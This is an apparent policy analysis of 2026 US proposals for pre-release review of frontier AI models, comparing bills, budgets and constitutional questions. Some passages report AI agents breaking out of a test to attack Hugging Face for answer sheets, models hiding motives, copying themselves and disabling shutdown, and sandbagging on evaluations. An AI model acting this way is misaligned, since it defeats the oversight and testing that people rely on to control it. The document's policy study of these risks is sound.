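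The lack of a statute is a weaker excuse than it may seem. Officials had been studying pre-release approval since at least early May, and they could have published a standard and a timetable without waiting for Congress. The administration had also scrapped Biden's requirement that developers report their safety tests, including attempts to bypass safeguards. Those reports would not have settled how serious the Amazon method was, but they would have given officials more experience with the question.

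### Criticism from left and right

Critics who disagree about how much to regulate AI make similar complaints about this version of regulation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration seemed "destined to give us something far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* also reported a worry in the industry that companies that have not seen the framework may decline to join because they do not know what they would be agreeing to.

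Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, objected that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). In September, the group and the Center for Democracy and Technology led more than 25 organizations from the left and right in asking the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that smaller and open-source developers were largely absent from the briefings. A small company with a promising closed model would not know whether to plan for a month's delay, while its largest competitors would.

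The Center for American Progress worries more about political abuse. Without public rules, it argues, a president could name one party's national committee a "trusted partner" before an election and exclude the other's, or approve one company's model while holding back a competitor's. These examples are hypothetical, but they raise a serious objection to the design because secrecy would make such favoritism hard to discover. Conner, who wrote the Center's article and the October list of open questions, wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

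Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute emphasizes the government's lack of expertise. He told Axios that fewer than 1 percent of people with AI doctorates go to work for the government, and that the administration had sidelined and underfunded CAISI. CAISI's operating budget is $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that it needs $84 million a year to carry out the president's AI plan. The FAA lost track of Boeing's MCAS software even though it had technical staff and decades of experience. An NSA official deciding on a frontier model may know a lot about cyberattacks but will depend on the developer to explain the model.

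The critics differ most on what should replace the present arrangement. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat sponsoring one of the bills on the subject, said in a public statement reported by Nolan that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned." Thierer instead favors less government control of releases. The executive order gives the central decision to the director of the NSA, which can question a developer thoroughly but has little practice explaining its reasons to the public.

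## Proposals for a statutory approval system in the United States

Most critics of the 2026 interventions wanted Congress to replace them with a law. Members of Congress had already drafted several, but none had come close to passing by December 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

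The proposals have moved away from requiring government approval. In 2023 the leading idea was to license developers. The main House bill of 2026 would let companies release models without approval, but would allow the government to stop them in an emergency.

### From licences to emergency orders

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability, and that a model should have to pass specific tests before deployment. That September the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a similar framework, in which an independent body would license companies that built sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The framework was a short outline, without the deadlines and procedures of a bill.

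A later Senate bill in the 2023–2024 Congress would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, chips and cloud computing together. Proposals since then have mostly dealt with models and hardware separately.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced another proposal in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Developers of the largest models would have to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who released such a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. A broader draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn has sections with nearly the same headings.

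On July 23, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It relies on published safety plans, outside assessments and emergency orders. The same day, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their models.

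Outside Congress, the center-left think tank Third Way argued for compulsory vetting in August (Sexton, 2026, *Check Before Launch*). Anthropic has privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress. The law firm Baker Botts summarizes the bill in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

| Proposal | Models covered | Who decides | Test | Deadline | Appeal | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
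| Blumenthal-Hawley framework (2023) | Sophisticated general-purpose models and high-risk uses | New independent body | Licence conditions, including tests before deployment | None stated | None stated | Enforcement by the body and private lawsuits | Outline only |
| Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Over 10^26 FLOP in training | Energy Department tests but cannot refuse | Classified tests with no pass mark | None | None stated | At least $1 million a day | Sent to a Senate committee |
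| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Over 10^26 FLOP, with more duties for large companies | Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | Imminent catastrophic risk | No review before release; orders last 45 or 90 days | Hearing, then a federal court in Washington | Up to $10 million a day, or prison | In House committee |
| Kill Switch Act (2026) | Computing cost over $100 million; company earns at least $500 million from such models | Secretary of Homeland Security | A serious incident has occurred | No review before release; five days to answer a petition | Petition, then a federal appeals court | Up to $20 million a day | Introduced in the House |
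| Third Way (2026) | Set by training volume and capability | CAISI or licensed private auditors | Is the model safe to release? | Any block is temporary; no length given | None stated | None stated | Policy memo |
| Anthropic's draft (2026) | Very large models from the biggest developers | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Near-term risk of mass harm from three named causes | No routine approval | A judge rules before any halt | Contempt of court for defying an order | Private draft |
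| OpenAI's chief executive (2023) | Above a capability threshold | New licensing agency | Specific safety tests | None stated | None stated | Loss of the licence | Senate testimony |

Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval has two parts, mandatory testing and a veto. Only Third Way's memo and the two ideas from 2023 clearly include both. The Risk Evaluation Act makes testing compulsory but doesn't let the Energy Department refuse a model that does badly, so a developer could release a model right after receiving an alarming report. The department might still delay a release by leaving its tests unfinished, because the bill doesn't say when a developer has participated enough to comply.

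The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, possibly including licensing requirements. The bill would also have officials develop options for nationalizing AI development if superintelligence seems likely.

Sexton mainly objects that the FRONTIER Act never requires anyone to decide, before a model's public release, whether to block it. He says he does not want to give the government a standing veto, but he also writes that a model that fails review should stay off the market, which is a veto regardless of who holds it.

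Another proposal may come closer to an approval system. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), which relies on a Reuters report.

### Finding out what a model can do

An approver's hardest job would be measuring a model's dangerous abilities. The model's ordinary answers understate them, because its developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests. Testers therefore have to look for wording that gets past the refusals, give the model tools and many attempts, and ideally test a version without safety training. The Risk Evaluation Act would require testers to be as skilled as sophisticated criminals and their attacks to be at least as good as those expected in the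 real world. A model could also do badly on a test on purpose, and the Act lists "scheming behavior," in which an AI system hides its true capabilities, among the incidents that the program should study.

A test in which no attack succeeds is also limited evidence that a system is safe. If testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, they can be 95 percent confident only that the true success rate is below about 1 percent. They would need about 30,000 failed attempts to get that figure below one in 10,000. These estimates assume that real attackers choose their methods at random, but attackers repeat whatever works.

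The FRONTIER Act's standard for approval is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Applying this standard depends on numbers nobody has. For example, no current test can distinguish a one in 1,000 chance that a model will help someone kill a million people from a one in a million chance. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths at the first probability but only one at the second, at which almost any popular product would pass.

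Anthropic's draft uses a narrower standard. According to Baker Botts, the government could act only if it foresaw a near-term disaster that would cost over $1 billion, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act uses the same two thresholds but covers more sources of harm, including chemical and nuclear weapons. Either standard gives a judge something more definite to apply than "safe to release," though officials would still have to guess at the probabilities.

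Testing would also have to continue after release, because developers keep changing their models. The FRONTIER Act gives Commerce 180 days to write criteria for what counts as a "substantial modification," which would require the developer to publish a new report. Publishing a model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it could qualify. Commerce could also order a new outside assessment of the biggest developers at any time. This would avoid the gap that updates leave in China's filing system.

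Each bill uses a compute threshold to determine which models it covers, and each would make that threshold hard to correct. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce raise its thresholds but not lower them. As algorithms improve, models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP will acquire the abilities that worry lawmakers today, and Commerce would need a new law to cover them. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, the Energy Secretary could propose any new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it.

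The Kill Switch Act instead sets its threshold by the market price of the computing, at $100 million. Assuming an H100 costs $2 per hour and runs at 40 percent of full speed, that buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly less than the other bills' threshold. As computing gets cheaper, a model of a given size could fall below the threshold, but the Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year.

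### What CAISI could afford

CAISI is the obvious body to do this work, and its budget is $15 million. If five companies each submitted a new model or major update every two months, CAISI would have 30 reviews a year and could spend an average of $500,000 on each if it did nothing else. The FDA charges a drug company more than $4 million for one application with clinical data, so four such fees would exceed CAISI's budget.

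Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year, a figure that also appears in a report by the conservative America First Policy Institute and in an early draft of the bill that became the FRONTIER Act. In the same example, that would come to about $3.3 million per review. He says observers across the political spectrum consider CAISI understaffed. Money would help, but CAISI would have to compete with the companies that build frontier models for the few people who can test those models.

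Fees could spare taxpayers this expense, but the FRONTIER Act charges large developers only enough to cover the cost of registering them. The Act leaves most of the technical work to "independent verification organizations," private firms that Commerce licenses and the developers pay. These firms would examine the largest developers at least every six months, including their private use of models. A firm that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce.

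Sexton recognizes that these firms could become rubber stamps because they work for the companies they judge. The bill includes rules on conflicts of interest and requires Commerce to revoke a firm's licence if its clients turn out to have inadequate protections, unless the firm had warned of the problem and proposed an adequate remedy. But it also makes the firms immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for willful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, so a firm that was merely careless would risk only its licence.

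The outside assessments would start slowly too. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and once the first suitable firm was licensed, the largest developers would have up to a year to get an assessor. They might not have one until 18 months or more after the law passed, long enough for several generations of models to be released.

### Delay and the people defending computer systems

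Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, expects approval to slow useful products without improving safety. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, he points out that developers often work on a cycle of months, while the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. He thinks the real weakness is badly maintained software, which criminals already exploit without advanced AI. He thinks the government should repair those systems and fund CAISI to test models with companies.

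The aircraft comparison exaggerates the likely delay. Filing in China usually takes a few months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was delayed by 13 days. Even a short delay matters, because a model that helps an attacker find a flaw also helps a hospital fix it. If nobody could use a model until the review ended, defenders would lose time as well.

Sexton's answer is a tiered release, in which trusted defenders of critical infrastructure get the model first. Anthropic did this voluntarily with Mythos Preview in April 2026. This is a good solution for the large operators given early access, but it does much less for a small clinic or a volunteer who maintains widely used software. Someone in government would also have to decide who counted as trusted.

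Tiered release would not solve the problem of a review with no time limit, so a statute would need a deadline and a rule for what happens when officials miss it. If a missed deadline counted as refusal, an agency with CAISI's budget could block a product simply because it had too few staff. Under the opposite rule, overworked officials would let through models they had not examined. Sexton asks for time limits on any decision to block a model but gives no number of days, and without one companies would have little protection against delay.

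Castro's alternative also has a gap. Voluntary testing works while companies want to cooperate, and he expects they mostly will. But he proposes no response to a company that sees a bad result and goes ahead anyway, which is when the public would most need one.

### Favoritism and political punishment

Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, expects a vetting agency to fall under the influence of the companies it regulates and to punish those that are out of favor. Castro also raises the risk of punishment, arguing that Anthropic would have had far less room to refuse the Pentagon during their dispute if the government could have held up all of the company's releases.

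Yet Londoño also thinks the informal system of 2026 may be worse than an "FDA for AI." A statutory agency has to give reasons, apply a technical standard and answer to Congress, and companies can appeal its decisions. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic had to negotiate in private, and the public learned of the evidence through the press. Londoño wants Congress to pass a law, though not one that requires FDA-style approval. His argument is a much stronger case for replacing the current system than for having no system at all.

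A statute helps only if it divides the power, and the FRONTIER Act gives much of it to one politician, the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can fire at will. The Secretary appoints the under secretary who advises on emergency orders, and must consult that official but may ignore the advice. ControlAI's proposed independent commission would give the White House less control, as would Anthropic's proposal that Commerce be required to persuade a judge first.

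The FRONTIER Act would require the government to use the Act's procedure when it restricts a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a company could ask a court to cancel any other kind of order issued for that reason. This would seem to rule out another export directive like the one against Fable 5. But officials who cited concerns about foreign users, or about a danger smaller than a catastrophe, could argue that the Act did not apply.

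The Act's effect on small firms depends on its thresholds. A company counts as "large" only if it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. "Very large" companies, the only ones that need outside assessors, have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. These thresholds would exempt startups from most of the paperwork. They would also exempt a new laboratory that had spent $20 billion of investors' money on a powerful model but had earned nothing yet, although it would still have to publish a report at release and obey emergency orders.

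Anthropic's framework avoids this because a developer that spends heavily can be covered even without high revenue. It applies to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Anthropic itself meets these conditions, but an established company can absorb the cost of testing more easily than a challenger that has just reached the threshold.

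### Foreign and open-weight models

Castro argues that approval would burden American companies but not foreign ones. The Risk Evaluation Act, however, applies to anyone who releases a covered model in American or foreign commerce, explicitly including open-source releases. A Chinese company that sells to American customers would risk losing those sales, but one that only posts weights online and has no American office or bank account could ignore a fine of $1 million a day.

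The case for approval is strongest for American open-weight models, because an emergency order comes too late once people have copied the weights. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order would also cover altered versions of a banned model and later models trained largely on its answers. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly work with them, so anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

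Requiring approval could delay the spread of a dangerous ability for about as long as foreign developers lag behind American ones. Scher and colleagues estimated China's lag in 2025 at six months. That is enough time to repair some of the most important systems, but the delay would not permanently keep the ability from hostile actors. If the lag disappeared, an American veto over open models would mostly affect whose models people downloaded.

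Castro overstates how free foreign developers are. China already requires its companies to register the services they offer to the public, and in late 2026 several companies held back model weights or removed cyber functions as Beijing considered export limits. The United States and China could agree on similar tests for open models, although neither has offered to.

### The attack on Hugging Face

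In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. According to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*, the models were trying to get the answer sheets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part in the attack, though mainly, it seemed, to understand how the test's scoring worked.

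Approval before release would not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI was still testing the models internally and a regulator that waited for an application would have had nothing to review. The attack is the clearest evidence so far for Sastry and colleagues' warning about harm inside the company, and it weakens the case for any system in which oversight begins at release.

The attack might also have fallen outside the Kill Switch Act, which Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) presents as a response to it. The Act lets the government order a shutdown only after a "covered incident," which it defines as something that happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing." OpenAI could have argued that everything its agents did was part of a test. The government could have replied that red-teaming, under the bill, takes place in a controlled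 environment, and that the agents had left it. The bill's text is dated July 13, before OpenAI's disclosure, so its drafters probably did not write the exception for this case. They could remove the ambiguity by limiting the exception to events that stay inside the test environment.

The FRONTIER Act does better on timing because it lets the Secretary suspend a model's development or internal use as well as its release. Large developers would send Commerce a summary of the risks from internal use about every three months, and would have 72 hours to report a loss of control. Before ordering a suspension, the Secretary would still have to find an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. A break-in at one company might not meet that standard, though agents that can organize such an attack might be able to do something much worse.

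An approval system could also require a permit before training, as *Certified Safe* proposes. But officials cannot test a model that doesn't exist yet, so they would have to base the permit on the developer's security and plans.

The attack also shows that a regulator's test environment would need to be more secure than OpenAI's was. OpenAI's agents broke out during a test of dangerous abilities, and a regulator would have to run such tests all the time. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, the Energy Department could also ask for the weights of every model it tested, which would mean storing some of the world's most valuable files in a second location.

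Shutting a model down may also be harder than flipping a switch. Semafor notes that models have already tried to hide their motives, copy themselves elsewhere and disable shutdown mechanisms. The Kill Switch Act requires companies to maintain the ability to stop a model and lets officials verify that they obeyed an order to do so. It would be worth testing that ability regularly on models that have some reason to resist.

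### When a licence to publish is unconstitutional

Castro's most fundamental objection is that AI models resemble software, publishing or speech, and American law generally punishes harmful speech afterward instead of requiring permission beforehand. Courts presume that requiring permission to speak, known as a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. Whether an approval law for AI would be a prior restraint depends on what the law covers and the grounds on which officials could refuse approval.

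In the Bernstein case, judges treated encryption source code as speech. Another federal appeals court agreed in Junger v. Daley in 2000, because programmers use source code to exchange ideas. But in Universal City Studios v. Corley in 2001, an appeals court in New York upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The judges accepted that code is speech but held that the government may regulate what it does when someone runs it, if the rule has an important purpose and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary.

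Model weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code does. People write and read source code, while a file of weights holds billions of numbers that no one can read as an argument. But researchers publish weights so that colleagues can study them, and the Supreme Court said in Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011) that creating and sharing information is speech. No Supreme Court decision settles whether weights are protected. Whether a chatbot's answers are speech is a separate question. In 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech.

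The reason for a refusal may therefore matter more than the label. If an agency refused to approve a model because it could break into power stations, a court might treat the refusal as regulating function, as in Corley. If the agency objected to the model's answers about an election, the court would almost certainly treat the refusal as censorship. China's filing tests include political questions, and US courts would strike down an American version. Rules for access to a model on the developer's own servers should also be easier to defend than a ban on publishing weights, because such access looks more like a service than a publication.

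A licensing law that does restrict speech can sometimes be constitutional if it has the right procedure. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made cinemas submit films to a board of censors. The Court said that a censor must decide within a short, fixed time. To stop a film, the censor must go to court and prove its case, and the court must rule promptly. Thomas v. Chicago Park District (2002) requires less for permits that have nothing to do with the content of speech, such as permits for rallies in a public park. Officials still need clear standards, and applicants must be able to get effective review by a judge.

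Anthropic's draft fits the Freedman rules best, because the government would have to persuade a judge before it could stop a model. The Risk Evaluation Act fits them badly. It sets no deadline or standard for completing the tests and provides no appeal of its own, although general administrative law lets a company sue over unreasonable delay.

The FRONTIER Act falls in between. The Secretary must describe the danger and bears the burden of justifying the order at a hearing. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding. But the hearing takes place inside the Commerce Department, and courts may not review a provisional order until a final one replaces it. The 18-day ban on Fable 5 would have fitted within the 45-day limit for a provisional order. A company could immediately challenge the Act itself in court as unconstitutional,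 but it is less clear that it could challenge a particular order on free-speech grounds. A judge could overturn a final order only for being arbitrary or unlawful, a fairly deferential test.

Mark and Scher, who considered limits on both releasing models and publishing research, conclude that effective regulation is possible if lawmakers prepare for such challenges. That seems right for a narrow law about dangerous abilities that have been measured. A law becomes harder to defend as it comes closer to a general judgment on whether the public should have a model.

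### Audits, disclosure and recall

States and the European Union have chosen rules that let developers decide whether to release their technology. Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, rely on disclosure or audits. The New York law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Such laws avoid most of the delay that worries Castro. They also face an easier constitutional test, though companies can still object to being forced to speak.

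How well audits work depends on what happens after a bad report. An auditor may find that a company ignored its own safety plan, and the state can fine the company, but customers may already have the model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers. Nat Purser of the institute told AP, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is harder to understand why they act as they do. Auditors face this problem as much as government testers do.

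The European Union has gone further, but it does not require government approval before a model is released. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission and to assess and reduce the dangers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model already on the market, and can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

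The Commission can intervene on lesser grounds than the FRONTIER Act would require, without finding an imminent catastrophe. Companies can start selling without waiting for approval, and officials can learn from how people use the model. The weakness, as with an emergency order, is that published weights cannot be recalled. A law could combine the two approaches by requiring approval only for irreversible releases and giving the government power to recall everything else. None of the proposals in the table makes this distinction, although it would exempt most products from prior approval and let CAISI's small staff concentrate on the most important decisions.

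As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The ban includes any requirement, aimed at reducing catastrophic risk, that developers get approval before releasing a model. The bill would not create a federal approval system in place of the state systems it blocks.

Trahan has since revised this part of her proposal. Under the outline she published on November 19, federal law would set a minimum and states could generally enforce rules at least as protective, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). Companies that want one national rule will probably resist. Baker Botts notes that Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on the same three subjects.

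### Prospects in the new Congress

None of these bills is likely to become law in its present form. The FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will expire and would have to be reintroduced.

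Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. The party has not settled who will write AI bills. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has not ruled out a special AI committee, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority.

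Democrats will also need Republican votes. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for requiring frontier developers to follow a risk management plan. That support favors a bill like the FRONTIER Act over licensing. Altman and other executives say governments should help supervise AI, but AP reports it is unclear how much oversight they would accept. Trump, who would have to sign any bill that lacked a two-thirds majority, has objected to anything that might hold the industry back.
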